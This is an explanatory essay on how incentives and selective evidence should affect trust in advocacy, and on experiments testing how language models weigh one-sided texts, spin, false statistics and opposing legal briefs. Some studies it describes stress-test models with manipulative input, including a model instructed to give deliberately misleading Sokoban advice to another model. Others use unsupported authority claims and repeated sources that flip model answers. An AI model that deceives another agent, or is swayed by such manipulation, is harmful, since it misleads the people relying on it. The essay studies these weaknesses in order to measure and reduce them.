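Suppose a neighbor recommends a credit card. If the neighbor earns nothing from it, the most likely explanation is that the card is good. A $1,000 bonus for each person who signs up would also explain the recommendation, which makes it weaker evidence that the card is good. Statisticians call this explaining away. The bonus matters less when λ, the weight the speaker gives to the listener's interests, is high, because a speaker who cares mostly about the listener would not recommend a bad card for the money. When λ = 0 and the speaker's reward is unrelated to the listener's, the recommendation does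 not change the listener's opinion of the card.

In the 2024 paper's experiment, the judgments of 77 people showed all three patterns. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes two larger experiments. In the first, 626 people judged recommendations of credit cards, houses or medicines. Each person saw 16 combinations of four advisers and four payment sizes. In the credit card version, the advisers ranged from strangers to romantic partners. The model's average predictions correlated with people's average answers at .94 to .99.

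A much simpler rule, which subtracts the size of the incentive from the adviser's perceived benevolence, did as well as the model. Each explained about 32 percent of the variation in individual answers. The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two by making the rewards shared. The credit card bonus, for instance, was now split equally between the adviser and the person who signed up. The model predicts that people will trust a recommendation more as the shared bonus grows, and they did, whereas the subtraction rule predicts less trust. The model's predictions had a correlation of .96 with average answers for all three products, while the subtraction rule's correlations were negative, between −.21 and −.59.

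The researchers had explained the shared rewards to participants and excluded 83 people who still didn't understand them. The result shows that people use an incentive structure once they understand it, but not how often they would notice one unaided. It also doesn't prove that people carry out the full calculation, since they could switch between two simple rules, one for shared rewards and one for separate ones. Either way, a large payment gives a reader of advocacy a reason for distrust only when it isn't aligned with the reader's own interests. A lawyer who will earn a third of whatever Harlow wins has a strong financial reason to give Harlow good advice about whether the case is worth bringing, but the same fee gives the judge no reason to trust the lawyer's brief.

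Researchers have since used this model to test language models. It assumes, though, that the listener knows who is speaking and what they stand to gain, and a document in a prompt may not reveal either. Suppose a reader finds an unsigned article that describes three of the ten inspection reports, all favorable to Harlow. If the writer is a neutral journalist who picked three at random, the right estimate is 84 percent. If the writer is an advocate for Harlow who had room for only three, it is 55 percent. An advocate is much more likely than a neutral writer to present three favorable reports out of three, so if the two seemed equally likely at first, the reader should now think it about 82 percent likely that an advocate wrote the article. Weighting the two estimates by these probabilities gives 60 percent.

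### What silence reveals

A selfish speaker's recommendation can be worthless. Harlow's lawyer was just as partisan in the ten-report example, but the brief still shifted the reader's view because the reports were real and the reader could check them. Economists have studied how much a decision maker can learn when interested parties may hide facts but cannot fake them. In the simplest case, the decision maker can learn all of the facts.

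Suppose a laboratory gives Denby's battery a safety score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and Denby can publish the score or keep quiet. If buyers treat silence as an average score, a 3, Denby does better by publishing a 4 or a 5. Silence then means a score of 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so Denby would publish a 3 as well. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, which averages 1.5, so Denby would also publish a 2. Denby gains nothing from publishing only if it has a 1, so buyers who follow this reasoning assume a score of 1 when Denby keeps quiet.

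In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved a general version in which a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal any of them. The salesman can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy) the buyer never rates the product below its value given all the data. But a rational buyer's ratings must be right on average, so they can never be too high either. The buyer therefore rates the product at its value given all the data, even if the salesman conceals some of them. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in 1980.

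The weak point is an assumption that Milgrom states openly, which is that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Readers of a brief often can't. Suppose the reader of Harlow's brief thinks it equally likely that three reports exist or ten, and knows that the lawyer would cite every favorable one. Three citations could then mean three out of three or three out of ten:

(0.343 + 0.009) / (0.064 + 0.215) = 1.26, and 1.26 / 2.26 = 56%

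A reader who knew that there were ten reports would have said 4 percent. Almost all the force of the seven missing reports came from knowing that they existed. So it matters a lot whether a court makes the parties list their documents, or a regulator makes companies register their safety tests before running them. Someone who knows only that Denby hasn't published a test can't tell whether it got a bad result or never ran the test.

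Silence is also weaker evidence when the author has an innocent reason for it, most commonly a lack of space. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favorable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The three-report limit in Harlow's case works like this, but those reports have only two grades, so the assumption rules nothing out. If the engineers had graded the danger from 1 to 10 and the lawyer cited grades of 9, 9 and 4, the reader could conclude from the 4 that none of the other seven was graded higher than that.

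### When rivals bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that whether adding an opponent remedies selective evidence depends on the decision maker. A well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision maker may not need competition between the parties. For one who is less informed or less sophisticated, competition is not generally enough, though it helps much more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

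Suppose there is no limit on citations, and Harlow's lawyer cites three of the ten reports and Denby's lawyer replies with the other seven. A sophisticated reader who knew that there were ten had already reached 4 percent after Harlow's brief and learns nothing from Denby's. A naive reader who had reached 84 percent now updates on the seven unfavorable reports and also arrives at 4 percent. Denby's brief also helps a reader who didn't know how many reports existed.

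This works in general only if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known and can prove it. That condition holds for whether the D4 is defective, because each answer helps one side. It may stop holding if the case settles. Denby could pay Harlow to keep the engineers' reports private, and then neither party that knows about the danger would have a reason to tell the next buyer.

Two opposing briefs also fail to give the reader all the evidence when space is tightly limited. If each side may cite only three reports and both do, a sophisticated reader ends up at 43 percent whether three, five or seven of the ten reports favor Harlow. With all ten in view, the right answer would be 4 percent for three and 86 percent for seven. Naive readers end up close to the sophisticated reader, at 40 percent, because they count three reports for each side at face value. Hearing both sides removes most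 of their error about selection, but neither kind of reader can recover what the briefs left out.

Competition can even reduce what the parties disclose. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies, each of which can reveal how well its drug works for each patient or reveal nothing. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. The entries give each company's share of all patients.

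| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

When two drug companies can each reveal only how well their own drug works, each sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does. A company that reveals its results loses the patients for whom its drug works badly, who choose the drug they know nothing about instead. Both companies therefore keep quiet, although both would sell more if both revealed their results. The problem disappears if each company can also reveal how well the other's drug works. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that, in their model, competition is guaranteed not to reduce disclosure, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party alone could reveal as much as all of them could together.

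Lawsuits come closer to meeting this condition than advertising does, because a court can force Denby to give Harlow its internal test results. Two press releases from rival battery makers may each describe only the company's own product, so reading both is less useful than reading two briefs in one case. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that revealing information costs nothing and that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. Denby could violate the second assumption by handing over the test results among 200,000 pages of irrelevant documents.

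A separate argument for advocates applies when gathering evidence takes effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares two advocates for opposite causes with a single unbiased investigator, assuming that the employer can't see how hard anyone works and can base pay only on the final decision. Such pay may fail to reward a single investigator's work, because strong evidence on both sides can leave the decision unchanged, just as doing no work would. An advocate has a clearer incentive to work because they are rewarded when the decision favors their side. Dewatripont and Tirole find that two opposed advocates either produce more information than a single investigator or receive less surplus pay.

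This is an argument about how hard people search, and it doesn't show that they report what they find. It also needs both sides to be able to afford the search. If Denby can pay for fifty inspections and Harlow can pay for two, paying both lawyers by results won't even out the evidence. But a reader who knows about the imbalance can correct for some of it. Suppose Harlow could afford copies of only four of the ten reports, bought them without knowing what they said, and cites the three favorable ones. Only one report is now missing for a reason that counts against Harlow:

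(0.7 / 0.4)³ × (0.3 / 0.6) = 2.68, and 2.68 / 3.68 = 73%

The same brief from a litigant who had all ten reports would justify only 4 percent, so a reader who penalizes both sides equally for what they leave out will be unfair to the poorer one.

### Claims nobody can check

When an author can say anything without penalty and the reader can't verify it, economists call the message cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the standard model in 1982. In it, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a receiver tries to choose an action as close to that number as possible. The sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed bias b.

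For example, a contractor knows what share of Harlow's garage is beyond repair, and an insurer wants to pay that share of the cost of rebuilding. The contractor would like the insurer to pay 12 percentage points more, so b = 0.12. If the insurer believed exact figures, the contractor would inflate them, so they aren't credible. But the contractor can credibly say "light damage" for anything below 26 percent and "heavy damage" for anything above. The insurer then pays the midpoint of the range, which is 13 or 63 percent. At a true figure of 26 percent, the contractor wants a payment of 38 percent, which is 25 points from either midpoint, and so has no preference between the two words. Below 26 percent the contractor prefers to say "light", and above it "heavy", so the contractor gains nothing by lying.

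With a smaller bias, the sender can credibly use more categories, each longer than the one below it by four times the bias. A bias of 0.08 allows three categories, 0.04 allows four and 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or more, no message carries any information. A litigant who wants to win whatever the truth is has at least that much bias, so on this theory "this defect caused the fire" would carry no information if it were pure cheap talk. A sentence in a complaint is slightly more informative because Rule 11 requires some support for it.

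Real senders tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often do so in laboratory versions of the game, and reports an experiment in which eight language models played the sender. The researchers scored messages from 0, for telling the receiver nothing, to 1, for revealing the number completely. At a bias of 0.12, the theory allows a score of at most 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often broke the required format. The models usually stated the true number plus their bias instead of using vague categories, even when instructed to maximize their own payoff.

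A receiver who expected senders to behave as the theory predicts would discard most of the information in such messages, while one who knew the senders' habit could subtract 0.12 and recover the number almost exactly. The insurer could likewise subtract 12 points if a contractor always adds 12. But once the contractor learns of this correction, adding 24 points becomes the better strategy, and the correction stops working.

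## How models respond to a single one-sided text

Suppose someone pastes Harlow's complaint into a chatbot with no other documents. A researcher could test the model by asking who wrote the complaint and what they stand to gain. A second test is to ask only whether the D4 is safe, and see whether the model allows for the author's motive without being reminded. A third is to add many pages of argument for Harlow and see whether the model keeps to a view that the evidence supports. These tests measure different abilities, and a model can have one without the others. In experiments so far, models have been much better at recognizing a motive or flaw when asked about it than at allowing for it when asked about something else.

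### Recommendations and sponsored videos

The simplest evidence that models respond to motives comes from a counting game in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the two counts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tested, with the same model in both roles. The second player has harder pictures with the same answers, makes a guess, and then sees a number from the first player, which is either advice or an answer the second player has spied on. Like people, the models moved their guesses further toward the spied answer, which wasn't meant to influence them, than toward advice. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it.

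Reasoning step by step made the models easier to influence. In three of four cases, they moved more than 60 percent of the way toward the other player's number, while people moved 34 percent of the way toward advice and 37 percent toward an answer they had spied on.

Wu and colleagues then gave ten models the task that researchers had used to study human vigilance, in which advisers who receive different payments recommend credit cards, houses or medicines. Each model rated the products, and in separate conversations it rated how much it trusted each adviser and how attractive each payment was. The rational vigilance model uses those trust and payment ratings to predict the product ratings. A high correlation between predicted and actual ratings means that the language model used its own opinion of the adviser consistently, whether or not that opinion was right.

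The best models did this very well, but the task made it easy. The researchers stated each payment outright and asked about all 16 combinations of adviser and payment in one conversation, so it was obvious what was changing. For a more realistic test, they took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models about the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. They also tried adding a sentence telling the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The table gives the correlations with the rational model, averaged over different ways of prompting.

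| Model | Recommendation task | Sponsored videos | Sponsored videos, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A correlation near zero doesn't show that the models believed the advertisements. Every channel had a sponsor, so motives probably varied less than in the credit card scenario, where payments ranged from nothing to $1,000. Less variation makes correlations smaller. The transcripts also contain facts about the products, which a careful viewer would use but the formula leaves out. However, the added sentence gave the models no new facts, and it raised the correlation for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The increase was statistically significant for 8 of them. So the low correlations were at least partly due to the models not using information they had.

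Two other results matter for legal documents. Even with the added sentence, the fit was generally worse for long transcripts than for short ones, and most briefs are far longer than an advertisement. When GPT-4o answered directly and in the first person, for example, the correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and about zero for the longest. In the recommendation task, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the advice was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice. A chatbot that explains a landlord's filing to a tenant is also helping the recipient. The three models in the table are about two years old, so newer ones may do better.

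### Detecting spin and repeating it

A more direct test is to change the slant of a document and see how much the model's conclusion changes. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 30 abstracts of cancer trials. None of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit on its main measures, but the abstracts made the treatments sound better than the results showed, which medical researchers call spin. An earlier team had rewritten each abstract neutrally at about the same length. In one pair, the original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparison drug, and the rewritten version concludes that it "was not more effective".

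When asked to detect spin, the 22 models were right 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97 percent of the time. Each model also rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. In the earlier study, clinicians and cancer researchers had rated treatments 0.71 points higher when the abstract was spun. All 22 models showed a larger difference, including those that detected spin with more than 80 percent accuracy.

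The neutral versions sometimes included unfavorable results that the originals left out, so readers had some reason to rate the two differently. But the experts rated the same abstracts, so this can't explain why the models' ratings shifted more than theirs. The experts also judged the trials in the spun abstracts to be less rigorous and less important, which suggests that the spin made some of them wary.

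The slant also carried over into the models' writing. Yun and colleagues had the models summarize each abstract for a fifth-grader, then asked three models to rate the treatments from the summaries alone. They rated a treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. Spin easily sways these three models, so the difference would probably be smaller with human readers. But the three models saw only the summaries, so the summaries must have kept some of the slant. A user who asks for a plain-language version of Denby's press release could get the slant without the promotional tone that might have made them notice it.

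Prompting could reduce the effect. In one approach, Yun and colleagues had the model check the abstract for spin, then included its verdict in the prompt that asked for a rating. This makes sense for a model that can recognize a problem but doesn't look for it unless asked.

### Impossible numbers and bad advice

Newer models show a similar gap with false statistics. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on workplace message threads in which four sources estimate the same quantity. In one thread, the other sources put a company's customer retention at about 82 percent and an analyst puts it at 49 percent. The model has to settle on one figure. The analyst's influence is

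(model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's estimate − others' average)

which is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. An estimate of 55 percent would score (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82.

Sometimes the analyst reported an impossibly small margin of error. With 2,400 customers, a 95 percent confidence interval around 49 percent should span about four percentage points, but the analyst's ran from 48.97 to 49.03. When researchers showed models a claim like this by itself and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the specific flaw at least 95 percent of the time. In the threads, however, impossible statistics were nearly as influential as valid ones. Impossible statistics scored 0.67 and valid ones 0.68 with Opus 4.5, compared with 0.48 and 0.58 with GPT-5.4. Across models, adding impossible numbers to a description of the analyst's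 method raised influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid numbers did.

In the retention threads, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval only 12 to 29 percent of the time. Even when they questioned it, they often went along with the analyst. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called the interval suspicious in its reasoning, decided to give the analyst "significant weight" anyway, and estimated 52 to 55 percent.

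Some failures occurred because models lacked the relevant knowledge rather than failing to use it. In the threads about advertising, the flaw was more technical, and models identified it at most 23 percent of the time even when they reviewed the claim by itself, so they could hardly have discounted for it.

Pradhan and Goley also told the models to verify each source's statistics. Trust fell in valid statistics as well as impossible ones, so they conclude that such prompts produce general skepticism. That conclusion fits Sonnet 4.5, whose scores fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones. It seems too harsh for Opus 4.5, whose scores fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones. If a brief relies on an expert's report, it may be safer to have the model review the report separately before asking about the case.

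A model that can solve a problem can still be misled by bad advice about it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. A second model, which had a correct solution to the puzzle, advised the player and was instructed either to help it or to make it fail. Players solved 88 percent of the puzzles with a helpful adviser and 37 percent with a harmful one. Grok 4 Fast had solved 98 percent of the puzzles without advice, but it was the worst of the five at resisting bad advice.

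The researchers scored vigilance from −1 to 1. A player's score rises when it follows good advice or ignores bad advice and falls when it does the opposite, so a player that rejects all advice doesn't get a perfect score. The researchers first told the players only that the advice might not be useful. When they warned the players that the adviser might be trying to mislead them, GPT-5's score rose from 0.76 to 0.96 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.03 to 0.63. Grok 4 Fast's score rose from −0.42 to −0.06, and the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

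Players that fell for bad advice on puzzles they could solve alone generally wrote less reasoning than they did without an adviser, while those that resisted wrote more. This suggests that the advice sometimes replaced the player's own work. The experiment used only ten puzzles, and its advisers could lie freely and respond to the player's moves, neither of which a lawyer writing a brief can do.

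### Who said it, and how often

Attributing a wrong answer to an authority can lead a model to give that answer even when it would otherwise answer correctly. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (September 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions, adding a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. The note didn't name the source or offer any evidence, yet in seven of the models it reversed between 45 and 88 percent of the answers that had been correct without it. It also misled models more than a user who claimed expertise and endorsed the same wrong answer, so training a model not to flatter its user may not teach it to question documents. Denby's phrase "an independent safety laboratory" could have a similar effect on a model that doesn't check which laboratory it was.

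Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured which kinds of source models prefer. They tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The model sees two tables, A and B, about an invented person, building or event. The tables disagree on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model has to choose between them. For each pair, the researchers calculate

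source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50 percent when neither table has a source. If that probability rises to 70 percent when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers average this preference over 7,440 pairs and show each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first table cancels out.

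Governments ranked first overall, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the sources were fictional, so the models were responding to the type of source, not to the record of a particular newspaper or agency.

Ranking sources by institution is a sensible default for a date of birth, because a registry has records that a stranger on social media lacks. But it considers only who is likely to know, not what they want the reader to believe. Suppose a city buys 2,000 D4s for its public housing and announces that they are safe, and then a tenant posts photographs of a scorched pack. The ranking favors the city, which has a purchase to defend, over the tenant's photographs. It also doesn't distinguish the announcement from a report by the city's own fire inspector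 that contradicts it. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that outside interests can lobby and capture institutions, and that no ranking is right in every context.

The models' preferences depended mostly on how often a text appeared, and hardly at all on how many people were named as its sources. When the researchers showed the government's table once and a social media user's table twice, the ranking reversed and all 13 models favored the user, although the second copy added no evidence. The average change in preference was 30 points. With two identical tables from two different users, it was 34 points. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the change was only 6 points and the models still favored the government.

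This is a serious problem for news about lawsuits. If a search returns a fire investigator's report and six articles repeating Harlow's complaint, a model with this tendency will usually favor the articles' account, even if all six reporters read the same complaint. Prompting the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by combining fine-tuning with a prompt about credibility, but they tried this on only one small model. All 13 models were fairly small by current standards and answered without reasoning first, so the leading models of late 2026 may be less susceptible.

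Even a correct opinion of a source may not affect a model's answers much. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (July 2026) ran 670,000 trials with 13 models and found that they gave more weight to a source's popularity than to its reliability, though both effects were small. Its benchmark attributes answers to real news sites. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that this benchmark separates models that misjudge a site's reliability from models that judge it correctly but underuse that judgment. Schuster and colleagues found a related mismatch when they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer significantly contradicted the preference it had shown when choosing between tables.

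Political leaning can also affect these preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that switching the outlets' names on news stories changed which stories models selected, and that the names increased an existing skew against right-leaning stories.

### How far one-sided arguments move a model

The arguments in advocacy texts can also greatly shift a model's position on questions that have no agreed answer. For *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) collected arguments written by people on 107 disputed questions in American public life. They tested five models on all the questions and another four on the ten most divisive. Before reading any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. After reading only arguments in favor, it supported removal every time, and after reading only arguments against, it opposed removal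 97 percent of the time. It supported removal 93 percent of the time after reading three arguments in favor and one against, but opposed it only 59 percent of the time when the proportions were reversed.

One opposing argument could undo the effect of a one-sided set of arguments. Llama 3.1 405B took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, every time it read only arguments against it. When it also read one argument in favor, it took a negative view 7 percent of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument shifted the answers to at least one question by more than 50 percentage points.

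Models didn't move this much on every question. In almost 40 percent of the combinations of model and question, the model gave the same answer at least 95 percent of the time before it saw any arguments. A few one-sided sets of arguments backfired. For example, arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B about 12 points more likely to support a ban. Arguments also made Claude Opus 4 more willing to answer. It refused to take a side on gun control 83 percent of the time without arguments, but once it saw arguments, even balanced ones, it no longer refused any question in the benchmark.

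Even plain one-sentence arguments can produce these shifts. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five models short lists of such arguments on 30 historical, political and religious questions. The share of questions on which a model moved to the arguments' side ranged from zero to 63 percent, depending on the model and the format, and most answers that began on the other side or neutral stayed that way. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the arguments' side on 10 percent of the questions at first and on 43 percent after receiving the arguments as a block of text. When Cisneros-Velarde used arguments from unrelated questions instead, its agreement fell to about 7 percent. So the model was responding to the arguments' content, not merely agreeing with whoever supplied them.

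Longer exchanges and documents can also change a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed its stated position 55 percent of the time, and 73 percent of the time when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position 27 percent of the time under the same persuasion treatment.

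In another experiment, models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Nobody asked them to agree with the material. Grok 4 changed 27 percent of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent, generally toward the politics of what they had read. When models instead searched the web and wrote a report on the same topics, they changed at most 11 percent. Geng and colleagues think the shift was smaller because models doing research read short excerpts rather than whole books.

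In a small follow-up, the researchers hid the sentences most closely related to each survey question. With the conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answers 83 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the full texts. Cisneros-Velarde found, by contrast, that unrelated arguments have little effect, but those arguments were single plain sentences. A book with 200 sentences missing still conveys its author's outlook, and the model may be applying that outlook to questions the book doesn't discuss. If so, checking every claim in Harlow's brief about cell spacing would not remove all of the brief's influence.

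*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (August 2026) compared eight models with people on real attempts at persuasion. The models' judgments about which arguments should change someone's view matched people's only slightly. Some models were too receptive and others too resistant. All eight were more resistant when they judged the exchange as an outside observer than when they imagined themselves as the person hearing the argument.

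### Marking down good arguments

A model can also dismiss a strong argument because it already disagrees with the conclusion. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. In one example, the sentence "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" got a 6, and the same sentence with "can" got a 1. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither offers any evidence. Models also sometimes gave a 1 or a 2 to well-constructed arguments for conclusions they rejected. Telling the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed did not solve the problem.

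The models may have rated true claims as more persuasive because accuracy really does make a claim more persuasive. To test this, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, so there were no facts about him to get right. They trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating of the bare claim that he is smart rose from 1 to 6, and its ratings of some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. These are extreme examples, and the average changes were a little over one point. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect.

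A model can take in advocacy during training or from its prompt, and the first can affect how it weighs the second. If it learned from advocacy in training that Denby's batteries cause fires, it may later underrate a good brief for Denby in its prompt. The user would see only that the model rated the brief as unconvincing.

Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models an authoritative document supporting a claim they had learned to reject, and asked them to check the claim against it. On misinformation, OLMo-3 7B overrode the document 19 percent of the time and Gemma 2 9B 90 percent. Whether overriding the document is a mistake depends on the question. A model asked whether bleach cures COVID-19 should not change its answer because a document says so. If the user asks what the document says, or how well it argues its case, the model should answer that question even when the document's conclusion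 is false.

### When a model should move

Triedman and Shmatikov take no position on whether a model should be more or less open to argument, and no single answer could be right for every text. In the example of the ten inspection reports, the same three citations justified very different conclusions, depending on how the lawyer chose them. A test that measures only how far a model's view moved can't show whether the shift was warranted.

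A model should also give more weight to evidence it hasn't seen before. Harlow's complaint may contain new photographs and measurements, and these should change the model's view of the D4. But a large model has probably seen most of the arguments about historic statues many times in training. Anyone familiar with that debate would expect each side to have several good arguments, so reading one side's list again is little reason for the model to change its position. It is even less reason for its answers to be nearly unanimous for removal after one list and nearly unanimous against it after the other. A user could reasonably want the model to explain the best case for each side, but the model can do that without adopting whichever case it read last.

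In a better test, researchers would change one thing at a time and work out beforehand how the answer should change. Repeating a table shouldn't change the answer, so Schuster and colleagues' result is clearly an error. Replacing a neutral author with a paid one, as in Wu and colleagues' recommendation task, should change it by an amount that depends on the payment and whose interests it serves. For selected evidence, researchers could show a model the same three inspection reports and say that the lawyer picked them at random, could cite only three, or cited every favorable one. They could then compare the model's answers with the correct ones, which are 84, 55 and 4 percent respectively. A model that had merely learned to be suspicious of lawyers might say 55 percent every time, which would seem appropriately cautious but would be far too low if the reports were picked at random and far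 too high if they were the only favorable ones.

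## How models decide between opposing briefs

Once a model has both Harlow's and Denby's briefs, it should be open to argument from either side. A judge who decides before reading Denby's brief has not given Denby a hearing. Lawyers call this principle *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side", and it means little unless each party has some chance of changing the judge's mind. But if Harlow would win with a brilliant lawyer and lose with a mediocre one, on the same facts and law, the judge is deciding on the lawyer's skill instead of the merits of the case.

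Persuadability is how much a judge's decision in a given case depends on who argued each side. It doesn't have to be zero, because a better lawyer may find a legal point that a weaker one would have missed, and the court should take that point into account. A better lawyer may also just write more convincingly, and that should matter much less.

### Fifteen cases that divided real judges

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured persuadability with 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, so experts disagreed about the answer and a model could not settle the case just by knowing the law.

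GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case, using only the facts and the central legal question. Each then wrote five more per side, also drawing on a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. In total, each model wrote 300 arguments, making 1,200 across the four.

The judges were 20 model set-ups, mostly the same models with more and less reasoning. A judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and had to name the winner. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so no advocate got the better cases on average. For any two advocates,

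pairwise persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 70 trials out of 100 and the other wins 30, the score is |70 − 30| / 200 = 0.20. This is how far the better advocate's win rate is from 50 percent. Doubling it gives the smallest share of cases, 40 percent here, in which the winner would change if the two advocates exchanged sides.

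The choice of advocate had a statistically significant effect on every judge's decisions. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63 and 91 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges, that range was 66 to 79 percent. The figures for the most lopsided pairings are probably a little high, because a pairing can be the most lopsided of six partly by chance.

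The 91 percent came from DeepSeek-chat, a large open-weight model. At that rate, swapping the advocates would have changed the winner at least four times out of five, so the case itself had very little influence. The case mattered more for most judges. One party won significantly more often than the other in 6 to 14 of the 15 cases, depending on the judge and what the advocates had seen.

Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, who presumably also respond to good lawyers, so the results can't show whether models are more persuadable than the people they might assist. There is also no correct score, because how much a good lawyer should help is partly a political question that determines how courts treat people who can't afford one.

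### Which brief comes first

The order of the briefs should not affect the result. To test whether it does, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the judge. Seven judges favored one position by a statistically significant margin, and five of those favored the second party. (The researchers count an eighth, a version of Gemini, but their figures don't support this.) Mistral Small chose the second party 65 percent of the time.

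Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. With no arguments in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer to a case 92 percent of the time. Two runs of the same prompt would then disagree up to

2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15%

of the time, so the 11 percent of its decisions that changed with the order may be nothing but noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97 percent of the time, which allows for at most 6 percent disagreement, yet reversing the order changed 18 percent of its decisions. Order probably did affect Claude. Adding arguments could also make a model less consistent, though, and the way to find out would be to rerun the full prompts in their original order.

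Models can also give more weight to what they read first. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which simulated jurors in criminal cases, found that the models' early impressions were hard to shift.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A low persuadability score can mean either that the judge worked out its own answer and kept to it, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. In the second case, it will pick winners more or less at random, and every advocate will win about half the time.

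Suttle and Lillis separated these possibilities with a one-sided test. A model first decided each case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then decided the case again from a fresh prompt that added one argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the party it had ruled against. The table compares six judges. The first column of figures comes from trials in which the advocates had not seen the original lawyers' arguments.

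| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Winner changed when order reversed | Winner changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% |

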